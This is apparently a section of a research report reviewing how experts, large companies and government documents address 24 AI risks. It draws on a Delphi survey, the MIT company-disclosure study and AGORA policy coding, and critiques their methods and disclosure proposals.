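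A large drop may mean that a risk is easy to reduce, or only that it started high, since a risk that starts at 21 per cent can fall further than one that starts at 11. The design can't separate the two explanations. The experts may also have imagined very different mitigations, because the researchers described the scenario in a single sentence. They deliberately kept it brief because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts could not judge. One panel member objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers do not economise on safety.

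The ranking was somewhat different on a separate question, for which all the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Overreliance came eighth on this question but twentieth for severity. Fewer than three in ten experts chose even the top risk, so calling it "the experts' top priority" could mislead.

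### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The study defines vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity is how badly the actor would suffer if the harm occurred. Responsibility combines Thompson's three tests of obligation, capability and causal influence. The experts rated each actor's vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5.

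The surveyed experts considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, but usually rated their responsibility as moderate at most. For example, a pensioner who loses money to a voice-cloning scam cannot change the model that cloned the voice. General-purpose AI developers and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, received 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks, while developers' vulnerability was typically rated 3 or 4. Infrastructure providers were rated the least vulnerable, at 2 on most risks.

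Air passengers similarly depend on engineers and regulators to prevent crashes. Saeri and colleagues make this comparison but argue that aviation has compulsory standards, inspections and liability for accidents that force the responsible people to act, whereas similar arrangements for AI are new or missing. A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Thompson labels the position of the exposed groups "Dependent on others". An empty cell in an index is therefore usually more worrying for a developer or a regulator than for a user.

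The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information (which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications), finance and national security the most vulnerable. Finance is especially exposed to fraud and to attacks on AI systems. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts mostly received 2 or 3.

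Some of these groupings contain exceptions. One panel member thought the low rating for the sector with hotels and restaurants was a mistake because the sector also includes civic and religious organisations. The expert cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

### Disagreements about responsibility

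The panel agreed most about extreme cases. Among pairs of actors and risks with a median vulnerability of 5, 81 per cent met the study's test for consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference comes from the test, which requires at least 90 per cent of the ratings to lie within one point of the median and a majority to equal it. On a five-point scale, a median of 5 guarantees that more than half the experts chose 5, but a median of 3 does not guarantee that more than half chose 3. The paper gives the required majority as over 60 per cent in one place and over 50 per cent in another. If the lower figure is right, every pair with a median of 5 automatically meets the majority requirement.

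Experts who disagreed about responsibility often understood the word differently. One gave governance actors a low responsibility rating for fraud, arguing that a regulator's job is to make somebody else fix the problem, and that judges are likewise not responsible for the crimes they try. Another argued that chatbot makers should not have to protect call-centre workers, since the call centres choose whether to replace those workers. A third, with experience of deploying AI, considered deployers primarily responsible for privacy because they decide what data to send to a model and how long to keep it.

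Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about responsibility as a whole, without separating who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. They also distinguish between disagreement about vulnerability, which better evidence could resolve, and disagreement about responsibility, which is largely about values. An index that borrows these ratings should therefore present them as one panel's view of who ought to act. It would also help if future surveys asked the three questions separately. A government may have a strong obligation to address AI misalignment but very little technical ability to do so, and a single rating of 4 doesn't show that difference.

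### Who was on the panel

The researchers recruited experts through direct email, referrals from other experts, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They invited 826 people by direct email or referral, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

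People who worry about AI are more likely to build a career around its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them. The panel study acknowledges this, and adds that experts may be especially worried about the particular risks they study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that research on catastrophic AI risk often meets scepticism even from experts. But concern extends beyond safety specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This does not confirm the panel's percentages, because people with very different estimates of the danger could all favour a slowdown.

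The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Environmental harm had the fewest, so its place among the five most persistent risks depends on ratings from at most 34 people. About 79 per cent of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only 12 worked in government and 9 at leading AI companies, the two groups to which the panel assigned the most responsibility.

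Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds, which is a respectable rate for a long survey. But if dissenters were more likely to drop out, the final answers would show more agreement than existed. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which reduced the work and may have helped keep people in the study, but also made it easiest to leave a rating unchanged.

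The experts are not proven forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues reply that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose test that estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would pass. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although for much larger disasters, with one tournament setting its threshold at 800 million deaths.

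### What "catastrophic" means

The study's most quoted numbers depend on a severity level defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a ratio of $100,000 per death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the highest estimates as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". However, an expert who expected a cyberattack to cause more than $100 billion in losses but no deaths could have contributed to that figure.

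Panel members noticed the problem too. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if most people were better off in that future. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, apparently dividing the $100 billion threshold by the five years of the study. On that reading, a fraud "catastrophe" is the accumulated cost of ordinary crime, and it is already happening. For AI misalignment, by contrast, one expert imagined a single disaster in which an AI system running laboratory experiments creates a deadly virus that escapes. An index that ranked the risks by the experts' percentages would be comparing two kinds of estimate that are hard to compare.

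The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The original threshold for a catastrophe was $10 billion, but experts who tested the survey found it too low, and estimated losses from current cybercrime already exceeded it. The researchers raised the threshold but didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap, because they thought it would make the survey more tiring without adding much precision. Thompson's slides show "severe" losses running up to $100 billion, so they don't show the gap in the scale the experts used.

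Saeri and colleagues defend the scale by saying that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common measure, and that they adapted the best one they could find. They admit that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that agreeing on better ones would take a separate Delphi study. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief and the 10 per cent line as a reference point, since small changes in the scale could push a risk across it. This fits awkwardly with their argument that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe "intolerable". The frameworks they cite are American guidelines for dam safety, and a dam failure is a much more definite event than anything on this scale.

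Readers also can't add up the 24 percentages, because a single disaster could involve several risks at once. It isn't always clear how much of a disaster to blame on AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every cause instead of only AI. If they wouldn't, AI may have become part of dangers that existed anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some respondents could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI, while others considered the main non-AI causes substantial risks in their own right. A future survey could ask for the probability of each harm with and without AI, which would at least show what the experts are assuming.

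None of the scale's ten kinds of harm includes harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts on AI welfare to adapt the column on human rights. Many of these experts found this confusing, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts. They warn against treating its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### Expert ratings of mitigations

The Delphi study provides little evidence about which mitigations an actor should adopt. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) had addressed that more directly in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures that developers could take would effectively reduce four risks from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Eight measures stood out for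 how many experts agreed they would work and how often experts put them among their ten preferred measures.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest to highest across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of a company's testing | 63–83% |
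| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The wide range for filtering shows why an index has to link mitigations to particular risks. The range for whistleblower protection is much narrower, perhaps because an employee can report almost any problem. At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so they evidently did not see a lack of technology as the main obstacle.

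These ratings show how effective the experts thought the measures would be under favourable conditions. The experts were to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. About 80 per cent of the experts worked in universities or non-profit organisations and only 8 per cent in industry, where people would know more about what the measures cost and how they go wrong. The ratings also give only the share of experts who agree that a measure reduces a risk, not the size of the reduction. If 91 per cent agree that incident reporting reduces a risk, they may all believe that the reduction is slight.

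Conversely, the two scenarios in the newer Delphi study give the size of the expected reduction in risk but do not specify which mitigations would produce it. Even together, the surveys do not show that, for example, independent audits would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent.

Measuring a mitigation's effectiveness would require comparing outcomes with and without it. This is fairly easy for a filter, because testers can send the same dangerous requests to a model with the filter on and off and count how many succeed. It is much harder for incident reporting, the mitigation the experts favoured most, because a company that starts reporting properly will appear to have more incidents than before.

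## What companies' public documents show

To learn which AI risks companies deal with, outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues recorded whether each of 200 large companies publicly acknowledged each of the 24 MIT risks, then compared the results with the Delphi panel's ratings.

### How the team searched the documents

The sample consists of the world's 100 largest listed companies, from NVIDIA down to the broker Charles Schwab, and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Of the 200, 89 have their headquarters in the United States and 26 in China.

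The team ran two keyword searches on each company's website and kept up to 80 results per company. They also made sure they had every company's latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for documents the website search would have missed, such as those on subsidiaries' sites. In June 2026 they emailed 178 companies a link to the list of documents found and invited corrections, and 16 replied.

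The team used a language model to screen 13,999 search results. Its recommendations matched human decisions in 80 per cent of 86 test cases, and a person made the final choice for every document. This left 539 documents, of which 223 were annual reports. Most of the others were sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies. The team selected 637 documents and failed to retrieve 89, which should have left 548 rather than 539, but this discrepancy in the paper's counts is probably too small to matter.

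The researchers then searched the documents for 165 terms, from "machine learning" to "prompt injection", and extracted the text around each match, producing 7,085 passages. They used a second language model, GPT-5.2, to classify whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which one. A general reference to "privacy concerns" counted only if the company linked it to AI.

For example, Intel warns in one passage that language models may reproduce biases in their training data, and that people can manipulate the models into producing misinformation and phishing emails. The classification labels the passage as acknowledging discrimination and fraud. It has no label for misinformation, although Intel mentions misinformation in the same sentence as phishing emails.

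To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The team used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, depending on the coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. To measure agreement on which risks a passage acknowledged, the team divided the number of risks both coders chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one chose fraud and cyberattacks and the other chose only fraud, the score would be 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two humans.

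So the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but people often disagreed about which risk a passage concerned. The figures for single risks are therefore less reliable than the figure for companies that acknowledge no risk. A human reviewer checked the evidence for all 4,800 combinations of company and risk, which should have removed many errors, but the paper gives no agreement figure for the reviewer's final decisions.

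### From 200 companies to 1,000

To estimate results for the 1,000 largest companies, the team counted each of the top 100 once and each of the 100 sampled companies nine times, because the sampled companies stand in for 900. For example, 41 of the top 100 and 16 of the sampled companies acknowledged discrimination:

$$\frac{41 + 9\times 16}{1000} = 0.185$$

The estimate is therefore 18.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.4 to 24.6. The same weighting can give one document a large effect on an estimate. Only one company in the sample, the publisher Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged competitive dynamics, in an e-book warning that some AI vendors may "cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. Because Wolters Kluwer is one of the sampled companies, it counts as nine companies, so the estimated share of the top 1,000 that acknowledge competitive dynamics is 0.9 per cent.

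### What companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62 per cent (54 to 70) acknowledged none. The top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, and the top 1,000 an estimated 1.1. In an index with a row for each risk and a column for each company, about 12 per cent of the cells would hold an acknowledgement for the top 100, and under 5 per cent for the top 1,000.

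The last column of the table gives the Delphi panel's estimate of the chance that each risk causes severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual.

| Risk | Top 100 | Top 1,000 (estimate) | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
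| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | 37% |
| Transparency and interpretability | 19% | 7.3% | 32% |
| Capability and robustness | 18% | 3.6% | 36% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% | 40% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% | 48% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% | 29% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 2.5% | 48% |
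| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Unequal performance | 4% | 1.3% | 35% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% | 47% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 0.0% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% | 50% |
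| AI welfare | 0% | 0.0% | not reported |

The first five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements, but the companies' statements are often narrower than the names of the risks suggest. Most of the excerpts that Saeri and colleagues publish under "devaluation of human creativity" are about intellectual property. Disney and L'Oréal are unsure whether copyright protects works made with AI, and Apple worries about infringing other people's copyright. An exception is the Japanese trading house Itochu, which describes the harm to performers when others copy their voices. The table therefore doesn't show that a quarter of the largest companies have expressed concern for artists.

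The examples under weapons and cyberattacks are about AI-assisted hacking, often of the company itself, and none discusses biological weapons. The Brazilian mining company Vale gets credit for acknowledging disinformation because it warned about fake news about itself. Companies do sometimes discuss harm to other people. L'Oréal disclosed that a tool for identifying skin concerns performed less well on certain skin tones and said it would offer the tool only to some consumers. But the pattern fits earlier research, cited in the paper, in which companies reported risks to their own finances and neglected risks that would harm the public.

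### Differences by sector and role

Companies in the information sector, which covers software, telecommunications and media, acknowledged far more risks than others.

| Sector | Companies in top 100 | Average risks acknowledged, top 100 | Average, top 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 18 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 14 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
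| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Other manufacturing, mining, farming and construction | 25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other services | 3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Seven of the 18 information companies develop general-purpose AI, but the sector still has the highest average without them, at 4.8 risks per company. The figures for other services are of little use because they come from only 3 companies in the top 100 and 8 in the random sample.

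On average, general-purpose AI developers acknowledged 8.1 risks, infrastructure providers 4.7, specialised developers 3.8 and deployers 3.0. These groups overlap heavily. Microsoft belongs to all four, and 96 of the top 100 companies are deployers.

The top 100 included only 13 general-purpose developers. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and two, Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged AI misalignment. Estimates for general-purpose developers in the top 1,000 add only two sampled companies to these 13. No general-purpose developer acknowledged power centralisation, but the confidence interval for that result runs from 0 to 87 per cent.

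### Whether companies acknowledge the risks experts worry about

Saeri and colleagues first tested whether companies acknowledge the most severe risks most often. They used Spearman's rank correlation (rho), which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Rho was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28. It was similar for the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, at −0.26 (−0.65 to 0.20).

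The paper describes severity and acknowledgement as uncorrelated, but the interval is wide enough that companies could be moderately less likely, or slightly more likely, to mention severe risks. The comparison covers only 23 risks (the team left out AI welfare). The panel's severity ratings are also close together, so much of their order may be due to chance, which would tend to push the correlation towards zero.

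The panel's five most severe risks included power centralisation and competitive dynamics, which none of the top 100 companies acknowledged, and dangerous capabilities, which only four did. Of the other two, weapons and cyberattacks was the second most acknowledged risk of all, and 16 companies acknowledged false information. The low figure for dangerous capabilities also depends on how the team separated it from other risks. Alphabet's safety framework covers models that could automate cyberattacks, which the team counted under weapons and cyberattacks, and models that could acquire resources to run copies of themselves, which it counted under dangerous capabilities.

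The team found a clearer relationship with vulnerability. Among the top 100, each extra point on the panel's five-point scale of a sector's vulnerability went with a 7.4 percentage point rise in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk (4.0 to 10.8), so a company in a sector rated 5 would be about 15 points more likely to acknowledge it than one in a sector rated 3. The gap was larger for fraud and scams, which 49 per cent of companies in extremely vulnerable sectors acknowledged, against 14 per cent in moderately vulnerable ones. Across all risks, however, companies in extremely vulnerable sectors failed to acknowledge the risk 77 per cent of the time.

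Part of the 7.4 points may reflect how much each sector publishes, so the result doesn't prove that companies recognise their own weak points. The panel rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to almost everything, and information companies also write the most about AI. The paper does not report any adjustment for how much each sector publishes.

The researchers saw "no apparent relationship" between how responsible a role was rated for a risk and how often companies in that role acknowledged it. They plotted the two side by side but did not report a correlation. Infrastructure providers, for example, were rated 4.8 out of 5 for environmental harm and 2.4 for discrimination, but 40 per cent of them acknowledged environmental harm and 48 per cent acknowledged discrimination. Deployers received their highest rating, 4.7, for multi-agent risks, but only one of the 96 deployers acknowledged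 those risks.

The paper also concludes that the companies most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Its own tables don't support that conclusion very well. The panel rated general-purpose developers the most responsible of the four roles for dangerous capabilities, and 31 per cent of them acknowledged this risk, compared with 12 per cent of infrastructure providers and 4 per cent of deployers. The pattern is the same for misalignment and security vulnerabilities. A fairer reading is that general-purpose developers are more likely than other companies to acknowledge nearly any risk, but don't concentrate on the ones the panel considers most their responsibility.

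### What silence can and cannot mean

Despite the paper's title, these results measure whether companies acknowledge risks, not whether they respond to them. The team also found that 71 of the top 100 companies, and an estimated 39 per cent of the top 1,000, reported at least one mitigation. Since only 68 of the top 100 acknowledged a risk, at least three described a mitigation without naming any of the risks on the list. For instance, a company can state that a person reviews its AI systems' decisions without saying what might go wrong.

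The researchers could not match most mitigations to risks, and they also had trouble classifying the mitigations. Two people coding the same passages agreed only weakly on the type of mitigation (0.24 to 0.42), partly because the list of categories was still a draft. The paper therefore reports only whether a company mentioned any mitigation.

A company that says nothing about AI risks may be managing them privately, or it may hardly use AI. The luxury goods maker Hermès, for example, has less to disclose than a bank does. Some companies may also handle AI-assisted fraud under their ordinary fraud controls and see no reason to mention AI. The team may also have missed documents, because it searched websites using English keywords, which work poorly on Chinese or Japanese pages. It found only seven documents in Chinese. Asking the companies directly was a sensible check, but the team received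 only 16 replies, too few to correct much.

A company's silence about a risk is more informative when the company publishes a lot about AI. Information companies do, and 39 per cent of those in the top 100 acknowledged toxic content, so they evidently don't avoid every unflattering topic. None of them acknowledged power centralisation, and a missed document or a lack of interest in AI is a less likely explanation for these companies. They may still have left it out as a legal precaution, since a dominant company that warns about concentrated power could be giving evidence to competition authorities.

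Model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, often report tests for dangerous capabilities, so excluding them probably lowered the figures for general-purpose developers. The team left them out because it was studying how companies govern AI and because its searches found them only by accident. It applied this exclusion a little inconsistently, since it counted Microsoft's notes on its Copilot products. One argument for the exclusion is that an investor who reads only corporate reports won't see the test results. Partnership on AI found that formal reports sometimes mention model cards without including the cards' findings.

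The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek matters most for the same few risks. If all three had acknowledged misalignment, the figure for general-purpose developers would have risen from 2 of 13 to 5 of 16 (31 per cent). A separate Partnership on AI review covers 13 model providers, including these three. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), more information than ever is available on how people use the models, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown.

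The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The bank is not among the 200 companies, but some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are. Saeri and colleagues state that no funder influenced the data or the analysis, and they have published the data and the code. Anyone who suspects the team favoured a sponsor can look up that company's cells and check the passages they are based on.

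### Why other reviews report different rates

Three other groups have reviewed companies' documents, and their results at first seem to conflict. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a study from Maastricht University, covers over 30,000 annual filings by more than 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024.

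The AI Company Data Initiative, run by the charitable foundation of the media company Thomson Reuters and the UN agency UNESCO, examines how companies govern AI. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) presented its first results in February, covering 1,000 companies, 48 per cent of which had an AI strategy or guidelines. The full report, *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026), covers 2,972 companies, 44 per cent of which had a strategy or guidelines. Partnership on AI read the formal reports of 50 large companies and found that 64 per cent covered fairness and bias.

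| Review | Companies | Documents | What counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest listed companies, estimated from 200 | Annual reports, policies and web pages | Acknowledging at least one of 24 risks | 38% (68% of the top 100) |
| *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* | Over 7,000 US-listed companies | Annual filings | An AI keyword in the risk section | 43% for 2024 |
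| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 worldwide | Public documents and companies' replies | Explicit evidence of a governance measure | 44% have an AI strategy; 28% report any impact assessment |
| Partnership on AI | 25 technology companies and 25 others | Financial, sustainability and AI reports | Any coverage of a topic | 64% cover fairness and bias |

The studies differ most in what they count as a risk. The Maastricht researchers closely read the sentences about AI in 50 companies' filings and sorted them by subject. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new AI laws, 8 on competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals, and 5 on risks to society. A company that warns only about compliance costs is part of the 43 per cent, but its warning fits none of the 24 MIT categories, so the MIT team could record it as acknowledging no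 risks. This also explains why US filings can contain so many competitive worries while none of the top 100 companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics". The MIT category covers companies racing ahead at the expense of safety, whereas most companies worry about falling behind their rivals.

The figures on jobs also differ because of definitions. Partnership on AI found that 32 per cent of the companies in its sample covered AI's effects on the workforce, while only 3 per cent of the MIT top 100 acknowledged inequality and unemployment as a risk. A statement that AI will make jobs more interesting could count as covering workforce effects without acknowledging any risk.

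Larger companies are also more likely to acknowledge AI risks and to have an AI strategy. In the MIT study, 68 of the top 100 companies acknowledged a risk, compared with 35 of the 100 smaller ones. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found an AI strategy at 60 per cent of companies worth $50 billion or more and 33 per cent of those worth less than $2 billion. Size probably also explains some of the gap between the 43 per cent of all US-listed companies and The Conference Board's 72 per cent of the much larger companies in the S&P 500, although the second figure is also a year newer. In Partnership on AI's sample, 80 per cent of the technology companies covered fairness and bias, compared with 48 per cent of the others, which is not far from the MIT team's 41 per cent for discrimination.

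The risks that appear depend on which documents are reviewed, so reading only one kind gives a misleading picture of a company's priorities. US companies must describe the most significant risks to their business in their annual filings, so they often warn about cyberattacks and rarely about harm to others. The Maastricht researchers found nothing about AI's environmental harm in the filings of the 50 companies they studied. Partnership on AI found the topic in the financial reports of 12 per cent of the companies it studied and in the sustainability reports of 24 per cent. It also found that 82 per cent covered legal compliance in their financial reports, but none did in their AI reports.

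The filings are also often vague. The Maastricht team found boilerplate in every group of companies, and found that the largest technology companies tended to blame AI risks on other people's data or misuse instead of their own systems. Partnership on AI noted that companies listed bias or privacy as risks without saying how likely or severe they were. The jump from 4 to 43 per cent is therefore weak evidence that companies manage AI risks better, although it is good evidence that more companies' lawyers think AI belongs in the risk section.

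The AI Company Data Initiative comes closest to recording what companies do. It chose companies by size and by how exposed workers in their industries are to AI-related harm, aiming for a 60-40 split between developed and emerging markets. Investors could nominate others. A language model filled in a survey for each company using only explicit statements in its public documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. The companies could then correct or add to the answers.

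Fewer companies report the more practical measures. While 40 per cent report that their board or a committee oversees AI, 12 per cent report a policy that a human must oversee AI systems, and under 3 per cent report keeping a register of their AI models. Impact assessments on data protection are reported by 18 per cent of companies, on the environment by 11 per cent and on human rights by 7 per cent. An index could record many of these as reported actions, though mostly in its row for general measures.

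These figures also cover only what companies disclose. Fowler, a member of the project's staff, overstated them by writing that 97 per cent of the first 1,000 companies "failed to consider" the environment when deciding whether to deploy AI. The method can show only that the companies didn't report considering it. The full report instead codes such cases as "insufficient information".

### Proposals for better disclosure

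Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on AI risks in three tiers. All of them would report on a short list of risks that nearly all face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each would then add the risks to which its sector is especially vulnerable, and those for which its role makes it responsible. A large bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks because of its size, on fraud because it is a bank, and on multi-agent risks because it is a deployer. It would also have to state which mitigation addresses which risk, the information the MIT team most often found missing.

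Climate reporting already works somewhat like this. Companies separate their direct emissions from those of their suppliers and customers, and one of the main international standards refers them to guidance for their own industry. *Unmitigated?* argues that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences, and can give regulators in confidence any details that could help attackers. But few companies other than those that build the most advanced models have anywhere to send a confidential report like this.

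The proposal would take its second and third tiers from the Delphi ratings, but this part needs more work. If a company had to report on every risk to which the panel rated its sector extremely vulnerable, a bank would report on 17 of the 23 rated risks and a software company on 22, so the lists would hardly be tailored to each sector. Regulators would need a stricter cut-off, such as the five highest-rated risks for each sector, but the panel's ratings are too close together to pick those five with much confidence.

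Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft released for testing in July, is more modest. It adds guidance on AI to the financial and sustainability reporting standards that companies already use, and creates no new requirements. This approach would be much easier to introduce, since companies already have the staff and procedures for it. In its earlier review, Partnership on AI held that each company should decide which topics are material, meaning important enough to influence the people who use its reports.

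The main disagreement is over who decides which risks a company must discuss. So far companies have decided for themselves, and none of the 100 largest chose to discuss power centralisation. Sustainability standards call for some companies to report their effects on society as well as on their own finances, which could bring such risks in. But each company would still judge whether its own power is a problem worth reporting, whereas under the three tiers someone else would decide that it must address the question.

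## What laws and policy documents show about governments

Governments can decide which risks companies must deal with, because they can make rules that bind every company. The Delphi panel gave governments and regulators some of its highest ratings for responsibility, so an index without them would miss some of the most important actors. The easiest evidence to collect about them is documents such as laws, regulations, standards and guidance.

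### Coding a law against a list of risks

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of these documents kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, an annotator reads each document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover features that make AI risky, the harms that could follow, the methods a government uses, the incentives to comply, and the areas where people use AI. For example, a rule that forbids employers to use a hiring tool without a recent bias audit gets the code for bias. A second annotator then reads the document and discusses any disagreements with the first.

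Annotators code only operative text, the parts of a document that create duties, powers or programmes. If a bill opens by warning that AI threatens jobs but only funds a research prize, they do not code the warning. This is stricter than the MIT company review, in which a similar warning in an annual report would have counted as an acknowledgement.

To test the method, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so some codes are much more reliable than others.

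AGORA's codes do not match the 24 MIT risks, so researchers from MIT and CSET coded the collection again. In the pilot study *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare over 950 documents with the MIT list. They first had five models and six human reviewers rate the same six documents, and CSET reports that they then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Six documents are enough to reject a bad model but too few to show how well the chosen model recognises rare subjects such as AI welfare, which may not have appeared in any of them.

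CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covers over 1,000 documents. According to a summary by the blogger learnbydoingwithsteven, the team replaced its five-point scale with three levels (no, minimal and good coverage) and rewrote the model's instructions to reduce its overconfidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* presents the results and describes them as indicative because a systematic validation study is still under way.

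### What the documents cover

The table shows the subjects that the most and the fewest documents cover.

| | Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | AI security vulnerabilities; governance failure; capability and robustness; loss of privacy; transparency and interpretability | AI welfare; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human creativity; power centralisation; environmental harm |
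| Sectors | Public administration; scientific research; information; national security | Hotels, restaurants and other services; management and support services; real estate |
| Stages of an AI system's life | Deployment; operation and monitoring | Data collection and processing |

Governance failure, the risk that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI, probably doesn't belong in the top five. The notes to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warn against relying on the result for this risk, because the model applies the category incorrectly. Nearly every law contains some language about oversight, and the Initiative found that the model counted such language as coverage even in documents that barely addressed the risk.

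Governments and companies focus on largely different risks. Only loss of privacy is in the top five for both the AGORA documents and the reports of the 100 largest companies. Those companies acknowledged discrimination most often, but it is not in the documents' top five. Devaluation of human creativity came fifth for the companies, mostly because of copyright, but is among the three risks the documents cover least.

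AGORA's rules for inclusion may explain part of this. The archive leaves out generally applicable laws, such as civil rights law and securities regulation, according to the *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that runs it. Three of the five least covered risks fall partly under older laws of this kind. Competition law limits concentrated power, copyright law protects creative work, and environmental law applies to data centres. Governments may therefore be doing more about these three risks than the map shows. No older law obviously covers multi-agent risks or AI welfare, so their low coverage is more likely to be a real gap.

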